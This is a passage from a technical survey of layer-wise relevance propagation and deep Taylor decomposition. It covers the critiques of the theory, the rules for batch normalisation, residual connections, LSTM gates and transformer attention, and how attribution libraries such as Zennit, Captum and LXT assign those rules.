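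The same construction covers several other rules. The directions and root points below are for the test neuron without a bias, whose relevance is 2.

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Messages to $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 and −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (6, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 and −0.4 |
| Z-plus | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Bounded pixels, from −1 to 3 | (4, −2) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.33 and 0.67 |
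| W-squared | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 |

The w-squared rule uses the nearest root point and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The rule for bounded pixels assigns positive relevance to $x_2$ even though its weight is negative, because lowering $x_2$ from 1.67 at the root point to 1 in the actual input increases the neuron's activation.

Montavon and colleagues prove that the w-squared, z-plus and bounded-pixel rules conserve relevance and never make it negative, each for its own range of inputs. The proof covers networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, non-positive biases and an output that sums the neurons. They call a relevance map with both properties consistent, but concede that a consistent map can still be a poor explanation. For example, a map that assigns the whole output to the first pixel of every image is consistent.

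To continue to the next layer down, the relevance there must again be an activation times a constant. Adding up the z-plus messages gives

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+ \max(0, z_j) \, c_j}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}$$

The factor multiplying $x_i$ becomes the new $c_i$. It isn't strictly constant, because it contains the activations, but Samek and colleagues argue that it depends only very weakly on $x_i$, which is one term among many in two nested sums. If we treat it as constant, we can repeat the same derivation down to the pixels, using the z-plus rule in every layer but the first. Montavon and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the relevance from the activations below it, which avoids the assumption but introduces some fitting error. Both methods produced maps of similar quality, and they used the training-free version for large networks.

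Montavon and colleagues then compared the derived rules with the older ones on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The quality of the deep Taylor maps depended less on the network, whereas the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogLeNet. However, the older rules produced sharper maps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work, so the theory didn't account for some of the best features of the rules it was meant to explain.

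### Three premises and the objections to them

The derivation relies on three premises:

1. A neuron's relevance is linear between the root point and the actual activations, so the slope at the root gives the right messages.
2. The factor $c_j$ stays constant along the way.
3. The range of possible inputs determines where to look for the root.

For a single ReLU neuron whose relevance equals its activation, premises 1 and 2 hold exactly. They can fail as soon as there is another nonlinear layer above. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and the output

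$$f = \max(0, h_1 - h_2), \qquad h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x - 1)$$

The network's biases are all non-positive. For $x \ge 0$ it computes the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the gradient as an attribution method, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the hidden activations are $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$. The z-plus rule assigns the whole output of 1 to $h_1$, so $c_1 = 1/2$, and the root point for $h_1$ is $x = 0$.

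**Premise 1 (linearity).** As $x$ falls from 2 to 0, the relevance of $h_1$ stays at 1 until $x = 1$, then declines to zero. Its slope near the root is 1 and the input is 2 away from the root, so a true Taylor expansion at the root would assign 2 to the input, twice the relevance available. The derivation gets the right total only because it holds $c_1$ at ½, although $c_1$ is 1 near the root.

Sixt and Landgraf state the general condition in terms of linear regions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and two points share a region if a path connects them along which the gradient never changes. A first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same region as the input. By their Proposition 1, expanding layer by layer can't enlarge the area where roots are permitted. The roots for a layer's relevance must lie in the linear region of the part of the network from that layer up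 to the explained logit. In the example, the region around $x = 2$ is every $x$ above 1, where the output is always 1, so the region has no root. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, which suggests that most of them are small.

Smooth activation functions such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions, but Proposition 4 shows that each recursive expansion then introduces derivatives of a higher order, up to order $n$ in a network with $n$ layers. It is unclear how these derivatives behave.

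Sixt and Landgraf tested where the roots fall in a network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. They computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary for two points to share a region, though not sufficient. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, the gradients matched for only 38.70% of roots, where the theory requires 100%. At 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the original input, so those roots can't explain the output. The plain, w-squared and z-plus rules also fell short of 100%. The network was small and untrained, so these percentages may not carry over to real classifiers, but even one counterexample shows that the procedure doesn't guarantee a root in the input's region.

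Defenders can answer that an explanation sometimes needs a root in another region. In the example, the z-plus rule assigns 1 to the input, as integrated gradients does, whereas the local gradient would assign 0. I think this is a good defence of the rule, but it doesn't justify the derivation, since Taylor's theorem gives no guarantee for a root so far away.

Premise 2 is that the factor is constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that no factor can be constant for all inputs, and that it is constant locally only if the roots stay in the same linear region. The argument from two nested sums doesn't fully answer this objection, because it concerns a change in one activation, while the search for a z-plus root shrinks every input with a positive weight at once.

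Dropping the assumption raises a further problem, because the next expansion must then account for how the root point changes with the activation. Suppose the relevance at some layer is $s \cdot (a - \tilde{a}(a))$, where $a$ is an activation, $\tilde{a}(a)$ is its root point and $s$ is the slope. Its derivative is $s \cdot (1 - \tilde{a}'(a))$. Let $a = 3$ and the root be 2. If the root stays at 2 when $a$ changes, the derivative is $s$. If the root is always $a - 1$, the derivative is zero. The relevance at this layer is $s$ in both cases, but in the second case none of it reaches the layer below.

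Sixt and Landgraf prove a general result for each case. By Proposition 2, if the roots don't change locally with the activations, the recursion gives

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ is multiplication element by element. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. By Proposition 3, if the roots do change, their derivatives enter the formula for the layer below. Nothing in the theory restricts these derivatives, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. They conclude: "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

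This conclusion applies to a broader definition than the method people use. Sixt and Landgraf's recursion requires each root to lie in the right region and differ from the actual activation, but it doesn't require zero relevance at the root or prescribe a search direction. Choosing the z-plus direction also fixes how the roots move, so a user who does this can't obtain an arbitrary map. But the theory would support a different choice equally well.

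**Premise 3 (the input range determines the root).** All five root points in the table are non-negative, so a neuron fed by ReLUs could receive any of them as input, yet they give five different pairs of messages. Choosing the nearest root doesn't lead to the z-plus rule either, because the w-squared root $(2, 2)$ is about 1.4 from the input $(3, 1)$ and the z-plus root $(1, 1)$ is 2 away. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to the z-plus line because finding the nearest root within a limited range can be difficult, and this line is certain to contain a root in that range.

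Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result like the one for Shapley values. They also note that the method's developers later recommended mixing rules and asking the user what kind of explanation is most understandable.

There are still sensible reasons to prefer the z-plus root. It reduces only features that are present, so an input of zero receives no relevance, whereas the w-squared rule gives relevance to any input with a nonzero weight. These reasons come from a view of what an explanation should compare the input with. I think deep Taylor decomposition is most useful for making that comparison explicit, because it shows which reference point a rule implies and lets a user judge whether that point makes sense.

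Sixt and Landgraf also tested the z-plus rule on a network trained to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, which it did with 93.47% accuracy. Earlier work had found that the rule highlights the right objects on this task. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and for a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted areas, but changing the answer being explained made no visible difference. So however the rule is derived, it can mark the right object without explaining why the network chose one answer over another.

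### Linearising at the actual input

Later work often uses the name deep Taylor decomposition more loosely. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, describe it as approximating the nonlinear forward computation with a linear function in each layer. In this version there is no search for a root. The expansion takes place at the actual input, and whatever the linear terms miss counts as a bias:

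$$g(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x) \, x_i + \tilde{b}, \qquad \tilde{b} = g(x) - \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x) \, x_i$$

Input $i$ then receives the share $x_i \, (\partial g / \partial x_i) / g(x)$. AttnLRP, a set of rules for transformers, treats the softmax this way.

The equation is exact for any differentiable operation, and it avoids the objection about linear regions because it uses the slope at the input. But without a root, the linear terms are not guaranteed to account for the output. If we treat the small network above as one operation at $x = 2$, its slope is 0 and its remainder is 1, so all the relevance goes to the bias and none to the input.

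Applying this looser expansion to every operation gives gradient times input for the whole network, by the same argument as for the plain rule on ReLU networks. A method that uses the expansion can differ from gradient times input only through operations it handles differently, for example by detaching a factor or applying the gamma rule, and those exceptions need a separate justification.

### The alpha-beta rule as a game

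Even if its assumptions are accepted, deep Taylor decomposition justified the alpha-beta rule only for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. *Playing the Network Backward* covers the whole family of alpha-beta rules with a different kind of argument. It builds on a result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025) that the output of a ReLU network is the value of a two-player game on the network's graph.

Play starts at the output and moves backward. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a neuron in the layer below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each visit to an input is weighted by factors collected along the route. The input's attribution is the weighted count of visits on the original player's turn minus the weighted count on the opponent's turn.

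In the version called the Stopping Game, chance selects the next neuron in proportion to the absolute values of the weights, and each step multiplies the count by the sum of those absolute values. For the test neuron, with weights 1 and −1, the multiplier is 2 and each input is selected with probability ½. The weighted counts are 1 for $x_1$ on the original player's turn and 1 for $x_2$ on the opponent's turn, which gives $(1, -1)$, the gradient. The game gives the gradient for any ReLU network when both players play optimally (Theorem 1).

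In the Routing Game, the players choose the next neuron themselves. Play first enters a positive or a negative stream with equal probability, which multiplies the count by $2\alpha$ or $2\beta$ respectively. Within a stream, a player's payoff for choosing an input is the logarithm of that input's contribution, plus a bonus for spreading the choices out, whose size is set by a temperature $\tau$. The best strategy chooses each input with probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$. Contributions of 6 and 3 give probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓ at $\tau = 1$, but ⅘ and ⅕ at $\tau = ½$.

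At $\tau = 1$, the weighted counts multiplied by the output equal the alpha-beta attributions on ReLU networks (Theorem 2). With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the test neuron has counts of 2 and −1 and an output of 2, so the messages are 4 and −2, as before. Theorem 3 extends the result to attention layers whose attention weights are held fixed.

These theorems include negative relevance and are exact, whereas deep Taylor decomposition is approximate. But they don't single out a rule. *Playing the Network Backward* calls them "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" because the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ are part of the definition of the game, and a different game would yield a different attribution.

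### Relevance as a signed measure

Xiong and colleagues ask what quantity LRP computes for a given rule. Their basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. Every walk has a relevance, and the relevances of all walks add up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through it. Relevances follow the rules of probability, except that they can be negative.

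A walk's relevance is the output neuron's share multiplied by the share passed on at each step down. Theorem 1 proves that an LRP-style backward pass computes the relevance of any chosen set of neurons, including sets spread over several layers, without listing the walks. Ordinary LRP is the case where the chosen neurons are one input and one output.

Theorem 2 relates this to an older definition, which multiplies the unnormalised shares along a walk. The two agree up to scale if, within each layer, every neuron's shares add up to the same positive constant. The epsilon rule fails this condition because it loses more relevance at some neurons than at others. The new framework can still include such rules because it rescales each neuron's shares separately, but for the epsilon rule, rescaling removes the damping that $\varepsilon$ was added to provide. In the earlier example, the rule sent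 2.4 and −0.8 from a neuron with relevance 2. Rescaling these messages to add up to 2 gives 3 and −1, the same as under the plain rule.

Normalisation helps most when inputs enter at different depths. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the answer. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, each backward step multiplies the total relevance by 1.5, so the scores of the earliest steps exploded. The normalised version gave step 80 by far the highest score.

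They also tested joint relevance on a small digit classifier, using the plain rule. For pairs of neurons in two hidden layers, they removed the neurons separately and together to measure their joint effect on the output. Joint relevance had a correlation of 0.947 with this effect, compared with 0.457 for the sum of the neurons' individual LRP scores. For triples that included an input pixel, the correlations were 0.447 and 0.010.

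The framework can be applied to any architecture by rewriting the network as a plain stack of layers, for instance by copying neurons forward where a connection skips a layer. But where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the user still has to choose the coefficients that divide relevance between them. Xiong and colleagues note that people typically set these to extreme values, so that one factor receives no relevance.

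## Why each new kind of layer needed its own rule

The basic LRP rules fit networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Most newer networks also have other components. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's value, residual connections add the outputs of two branches, and the gates of recurrent networks multiply two computed quantities. LRP can handle all of these, but each one requires choices that conservation doesn't determine.

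### Folding batch normalisation

Batch normalisation stabilises training by adjusting the mean and spread of each neuron's values. After training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ are fixed numbers, so the layer only scales and shifts its input $u$:

$$y = su + t, \qquad s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}, \qquad t = c - s\mu$$

Training sets $a$ and $c$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

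An implementer can bypass this layer, passing relevance through it unchanged, or fold it into the neighbouring linear layer. If $u = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$, then

$$y = \sum_i x_i (s w_i) + (sb + t)$$

so one linear layer with weights $s w_i$ and bias $sb + t$ computes the same output. Folding is an example of canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form without changing the function it computes.

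Under the plain rule, folding makes no difference to the scores. If batch normalisation stays a separate layer with $t$ as its bias, input $i$ receives

$$\frac{x_i w_i}{u} \cdot \frac{su}{y} R = \frac{x_i s w_i}{y} R$$

and the right side is also the message in the folded network. Take the test neuron from earlier, with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and −1, so that $u = 2$. If $s = 2$ and $t = -1$, the output is 3, and we assume the relevance is too. The inputs receive 6 and −2 with or without folding. Bypassing the layer gives them 4.5 and −1.5. The two results differ by a factor of $y/(su)$, which varies from neuron to neuron, so bypassing can change the pattern of the relevance map as well as its total.

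Other rules can give different scores before and after folding. The epsilon rule dampens relevance twice if the layers are separate and once if they are folded. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the inputs receive 4.1 and −1.4 before folding, and 5.1 and −1.7 after.

Biases matter for rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. If $t$ is 1 instead, the output and the relevance are 5. In the folded network, a z-plus rule that counts a positive bias as an extra recipient divides this relevance between the bias of 1 and $x_1$'s contribution of 6, so $x_1$ receives about 4.3. In separate layers, the same rule divides it between the shift and the net value of 4, so $x_1$ receives 4. If the rule ignores biases and the scale is positive, the scale cancels out, and folding gives the same scores as bypassing.

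A negative scale can reverse the explanation. Let $s = -1$ and $t = 3$, so the output and the relevance are both 1. Folding the scale into the weights makes them −1 and 1, and the z-plus rule then sends all the relevance to $x_2$. Bypassing sends all of it to $x_1$, although raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

Some networks apply batch normalisation before the linear layer instead. The algebra for merging the two is similar, unless the layer is a convolution that pads the image border with zeros. These zeros are added after batch normalisation, so they don't receive its shift. The folded bias would therefore have to vary near the border, but a standard convolution has only one bias per filter. DenseNet, an image classifier in which each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks, also puts a ReLU between the two layers. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter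 Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) solve this by swapping the ReLU and the batch normalisation. Their replacement for the ReLU has its threshold at the input value for which batch normalisation outputs zero. The normalisation can then merge with the convolution after it.

The evidence that folding improves explanations is mixed. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, visually compared the maps from folding and bypassing on small image classifiers. Folding gave better maps for convolutional networks. For fully connected digit classifiers with batch normalisation, both methods highlighted the whole centre of the image, even though the classifiers were over 97% accurate.

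Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness by blurring the most relevant regions first and averaging the drop in the model's output. With a mixture of the epsilon and z-plus rules, canonization raised the score from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and left it at 0.30 on ResNet-18. With the alpha-beta rule, it lowered the score on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20. Canonization makes LRP depend less on how the network is written, but it doesn't guarantee a more faithful map.

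### Dividing relevance between two branches

A residual connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, consists mainly of blocks with these connections. At the addition, LRP has to divide relevance between the skip branch, with value $h_s$, and the main branch, with value $h_m$.

An addition is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1, so the plain rule applies, but it assigns very large relevance values when the branches nearly cancel. With a relevance of 2, branches of 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, receive 60 and −58.

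Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, avoid this by using absolute values:

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|} R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|} R$$

Each share is now between 0 and 1. Branches of 3 and −1 receive 1.5 and 0.5, and branches of 3 and −2.9 receive about 1.02 and 0.98. The drawback, which Bach and colleagues' absolute-value example illustrated, is that a branch that lowered the sum receives relevance as if it had raised it.

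Otsuki and colleagues also tried splitting relevance equally. Separately, they tested whether a skip branch should receive any relevance when it only copies its input. When a block changes the size of its data, the skip branch applies a linear projection instead of copying. They scored each version on ImageNet photographs by inserting pixels in order of relevance and then deleting them in the same order. The score is the area under the predicted-probability curve during insertion minus the area during deletion.

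| Copying skip branches | Equal split | Split by absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Receive nothing | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Receive a share | 0.517 | 0.545 |

The best version beat the strongest competing method, Grad-CAM, which scored 0.371. However, much of the advantage came from rounding the finished map to a small number of levels, which is not part of propagation. Otsuki and colleagues added this step because the raw map concentrates too heavily on irrelevant regions. In their test, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. The choice of splitting rule never changed the score by more than 0.035.

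They also bypass batch normalisation and use the z-plus rule for convolutions, so a negative scale could send relevance to the wrong inputs. They confirm on 100 images that the relevance adds up to the predicted probability at three depths of the network. This check can't reveal the problem, because bypassing a layer always conserves relevance.

### Gates in LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. At step $t$, a cell's state $c_t$ and output $y_t$ are

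$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the candidate for new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep, how much new content to store and how much to output. The network computes them from the current input and its own previous outputs, so each product contains two quantities that depend on the input.

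Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, introduced a rule for products of a gate and a signal that gives all the relevance to the signal ($z_t$, for example) and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, explain that the rule does this because the designers of LSTMs meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

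They support this with a deep Taylor argument. Suppose the relevance of a product is

$$R = c \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s)$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values from which the network computes the gate and the signal, and $c$ is a constant. The sigmoid is never zero, so every root point has $z_s = 0$. The nearest one leaves $z_g$ where it is, so the gate's first-order term is zero. The signal's term has the wrong size, though, because tanh flattens out. At $z_s = 2$, it is about twice the relevance available. The decomposition becomes exact if the identity function or a ReLU replaces tanh. If the signal also passes through a sigmoid, the argument no longer works, and Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for that case.

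Other researchers divided relevance in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal, as if the network had added them instead of multiplying them. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the sum is 0.1, so the gate receives 5 times the available relevance and the signal −4 times. Dividing relevance equally or in proportion to absolute values avoids such large shares.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues compared the four rules in two experiments. In the first, they trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another and measured how much of the relevance each rule assigned to those two numbers. In the second, they took film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, removed up to three words from each, starting with the most relevant, and measured the loss of accuracy. They scaled this loss so that 0 is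 the loss from removing random words and 100 is the loss from removing words chosen by occlusion, which blanks out each word and measures the change in the predicted probability.

| Rule for products | Relevance on the two numbers | Effect of removing words |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 99.3% | 97 |
| Proportional | 15.0% | 15 |
| By absolute value | 15.1% | −1 |
| Equal | 42.3% | −3 |

All four rules conserve relevance at the product, but two of them did no better than chance at finding important words. Gradient times input scored 98.3% and 66, so the subtraction task alone couldn't show an advantage for LRP.

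The rule is limited because it assigns zero relevance to an input that affects the output only through a gate. Negations in the film-review model still received relevance. In phrases like "not good", the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word had −1.4. But a negation can influence the signal as well as the gate, so the rule may still miss part of its effect.

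*RUDDER* (2018), a method for assigning credit in reinforcement learning, changes the network instead. It fixes the forget gate $f_t$ at 1 and disconnects the other gates from the external input, so that input can reach the memory only through the signal. Fixing the forget gate also prevents relevance from fading over time. With a forget gate of 0.9, only about half a percent would remain after 50 steps. But these changes require training a new model, so they don't help to explain an existing LSTM.

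Pahde and colleagues applied the signal rule to gates in EfficientNet, an image classifier. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends the rule to attention, treating the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. It also shows that detaching the gate implements the rule.

### How software attaches rules to modules

*iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the early general libraries for attribution. iNNvestigate works with networks built in Keras, a deep learning library, and splits each attribution method into a forward and a backward computation per layer. A developer writes only the parts that differ from ordinary backpropagation, and the library traverses the network. It supports several LRP rules and comes with examples for networks such as VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet.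 The paper's comparison figure has blank panels where a method doesn't yet support an architecture, because someone still has to write the missing backward step.

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, looks up each module's type in a short table. Two-dimensional convolutions, linear layers, pooling layers, two-dimensional batch normalisation and a special addition module get the epsilon rule by default. ReLU, tanh and dropout need no rule. For any other module, including a one-dimensional convolution, Captum stops with an error, and the user must attach a rule by hand. The check covers only modules, so it doesn't detect an addition written with a plus sign.

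*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes assigning the right rule to every layer as the biggest challenge in using methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation. The library it presents, Zennit, assigns rules with composites, which map a module's properties, such as its type, name and position, to a rule. One built-in composite uses the bounded-pixel rule for the first layer, the gamma rule for later convolutions and the epsilon rule for fully connected layers. Before applying the rules, Zennit can run canonizers, which temporarily rewrite the model. They fold batch normalisation into neighbouring layers and turn ResNet's inline additions into modules that can have rules.

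Unlike Captum, Zennit leaves the ordinary gradient in place for any layer without a rule. This is correct for max pooling, concatenation and indexing, but can cause serious errors elsewhere. In the first batch normalisation example, the ordinary gradient would multiply the relevance by the scale, turning 3 into 6. At an inline addition, it would send the full relevance to both branches, doubling the total. If every other layer conserved relevance, the additions in ResNet50's 16 blocks would multiply the total by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000.

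Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* explains how to handle an unsupported model. Users who control the code can rebuild a module from smaller modules that already have rules. Otherwise, they can write a canonizer that temporarily makes the same change. If the computation can't be split into such modules, they can write a new rule for the whole module.

For transformers, the recommended version of LXT modifies the model's code so that gradient times input gives the desired relevance. Ordinary additions need no special treatment because gradient times input already divides relevance in proportion to the two terms. An older version passes relevance directly in place of gradients. According to LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications*, users of that version had to replace every operation whose gradient differs from its LRP rule, including the inline additions in residual connections.

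LXT now lists support for Llama, Qwen 2 and 3, Gemma 3, BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, and its developers say the list isn't exhaustive. Results for supported models aren't always reliable, though, and the developers warn in LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token.

To add a model, a user writes a file that modifies the model's activation functions, normalisation layers and products of computed quantities. Anything left unmodified keeps its ordinary gradient. The developers note that Hugging Face regularly updates the model code these files depend on, which breaks them. *Debug XAI*, a toolkit on GitHub that includes a copy of LXT, has separate files for each model family, including one for OLMo 3.

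### Can a list of module rules ever be complete?

Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias argue that no list of module rules can be complete, because designers can always invent new modules. Much of the work of writing rules is also redundant, since the rules for different modules repeat the same treatment of additions and multiplications.

Module rules could still be practical without an upper limit on their number, because popular models reuse many of the same parts. LXT's instructions suggest that the problem is more maintenance than theory. They prescribe nearly the same few changes for every language model, but someone has to find the right lines in each codebase and repeat the work when the code changes. That repeated work is a reason to automate the process, even if entirely new modules are rare.

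The main advantage of module-level rules is that they can use knowledge of what a block is for. Anders and colleagues describe choosing rules according to a module's function and context. When an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, the software records a product of two tensors, and the multiplication alone doesn't show which tensor is the gate. Yet giving the gate no relevance, rather than half the relevance, raised the word-removal score from −3 to 97.

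A layer's position in the network can matter too. Pahde and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of $\gamma$ values on the image classifier VGG-13, each with and without canonization. Large values in the lowest convolutions improved faithfulness and reduced noise. The values in those layers also largely determined how stable the maps were under small changes to the input, while those in other layers had no effect on stability. A rule applied identically to every convolution can't take advantage of these differences.

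But knowing a block's purpose doesn't always determine the rule. Many language models contain feed-forward blocks in which one branch gates another, much as in an LSTM. LXT divides relevance equally between the two branches, the same rule that did no better than chance for the LSTM on film reviews.

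## Rules for attention in transformers

Transformers combine several of these difficulties. Attention multiplies computed quantities together, as an LSTM's gates do. The normalisation layers recompute their statistics for every input, so implementers can't fold them into the weights as they can with batch normalisation. Two sets of rules, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, are the usual starting points. They treat normalisation the same way but differ in whether they propagate relevance through the softmax.

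### Where gradient times input stops conserving

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head takes a matrix $X$ with one row per token and computes

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The entry $Z_{ji}$ is the attention score of token $i$ for the query of token $j$. The softmax acts on each row of $Z$ separately, so the output for token $j$ is the weighted average $o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$.

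The query, key and value projections are linear and add no new difficulty. The products $QK^\top$ and $AV$ each have degree 2 in their two factors, so gradient times input doubles the relevance at each of them. The softmax has no fixed degree, so it can create or destroy relevance.

To find the combined effect, multiply all queries, keys and values by a number $t$. The scores grow by $t^2$, so the output becomes

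$$o_j(t) = t \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(t^2 z)_i \, v_i$$

where $z$ is row $j$ of $Z$. The derivative at $t = 1$ is the total that gradient times input assigns when it explains $o_j$:

$$o_j + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(z, v), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_j(z, v) = \sum_i A_{ji} z_i v_i - \Big(\sum_i A_{ji} z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i A_{ji} v_i\Big)$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with high scores also have high values. Relevance is conserved only if the covariance is zero, which is unlikely because the network computes scores and values from the same tokens. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove an equivalent result in *XAI for Transformers*. They assume that the scores and inputs average zero, but the derivation above doesn't need this assumption.

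Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) causes a more severe failure. It centres and rescales the features of a token:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \delta}}$$

If the small constant $\delta$ were zero, doubling every $x_i$ would leave every $y_i$ unchanged. The function would have degree 0, and by Euler's identity the attributions would sum to exactly zero, whatever the later layers compute from $y$. With $\delta$ included, the result is

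$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \delta} \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

For a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

RMSNorm, a variant common in language models, skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. For features 7 and 1, the root mean square is 5 and the outputs are 1.4 and 0.2. For the first output, gradient times input assigns 0.028 to the first feature and −0.028 to the second. These sum to zero, although the output is 1.4.

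Skip connections carry some relevance around the normalisation layers inside the blocks. But many language models also normalise the last hidden vector just before computing the logits, and no skip connection bypasses this final normalisation. Ali and colleagues compared summed attributions with outputs on a transformer that classified handwritten digits, each represented as a graph of image patches. For gradient times input, the sums and the outputs were almost anticorrelated.

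### CP-LRP: fixed attention weights

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by detaching. In every head they treat the attention weights $A$ as constants, which makes the output a linear function of the values. The plain rule then gives, separately for each coordinate,

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_i}{\sum_k A_{jk} v_k} R(o_j)$$

They detach the denominator in every LayerNorm, leaving only the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear. In the RMSNorm example, the first feature now receives the full 1.4 and the second receives nothing.

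Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. A user adds two detach calls to the model's code and then computes gradient times input as usual. Each explanation takes 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified version, because the backward pass computes fewer derivatives. The attributions add up to roughly the model's output, and Ali and colleagues think the remaining gap comes from biases in the linear layers.

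CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Ali and colleagues defend this by analogy with the LSTM rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In their tests, detaching LayerNorm accounted for most of the improvement over gradient times input, and detaching the attention weights added comparatively little.

### AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention weights in the explanation. This requires a rule for products and a rule for the softmax.

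For a product of two computed numbers, each factor receives half the relevance. They justify this with Shapley values and a baseline of zero. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so the factors are interchangeable and must receive equal shares. For the matrix product $O = AV$, the plain rule first divides the relevance of each output among the terms of its sum, and each term is then split in half:

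$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} R(O_{jp})$$

In practice, a small $\varepsilon$ stabilises the denominators. The same rule applies to $QK^\top$. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers omitted the factor of 2 and so doubled the relevance at every product.

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use the looser Taylor expansion at the actual input, including its bias term. If $s_i$ are the outputs and $z_i$ the inputs, the derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ when $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise. Multiplying by $z_i R(s_j)/s_j$ and adding up over $j$ gives

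$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

AttnLRP argues that the softmax needs a bias term because, when all $N$ input scores are zero, each output weight is still $1/N$, and that value can't be attributed to any input.

AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division in normalisation, as CP-LRP does. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion at zero. Each output of the division depends only on its own input there, so this input must receive all of the output's relevance.

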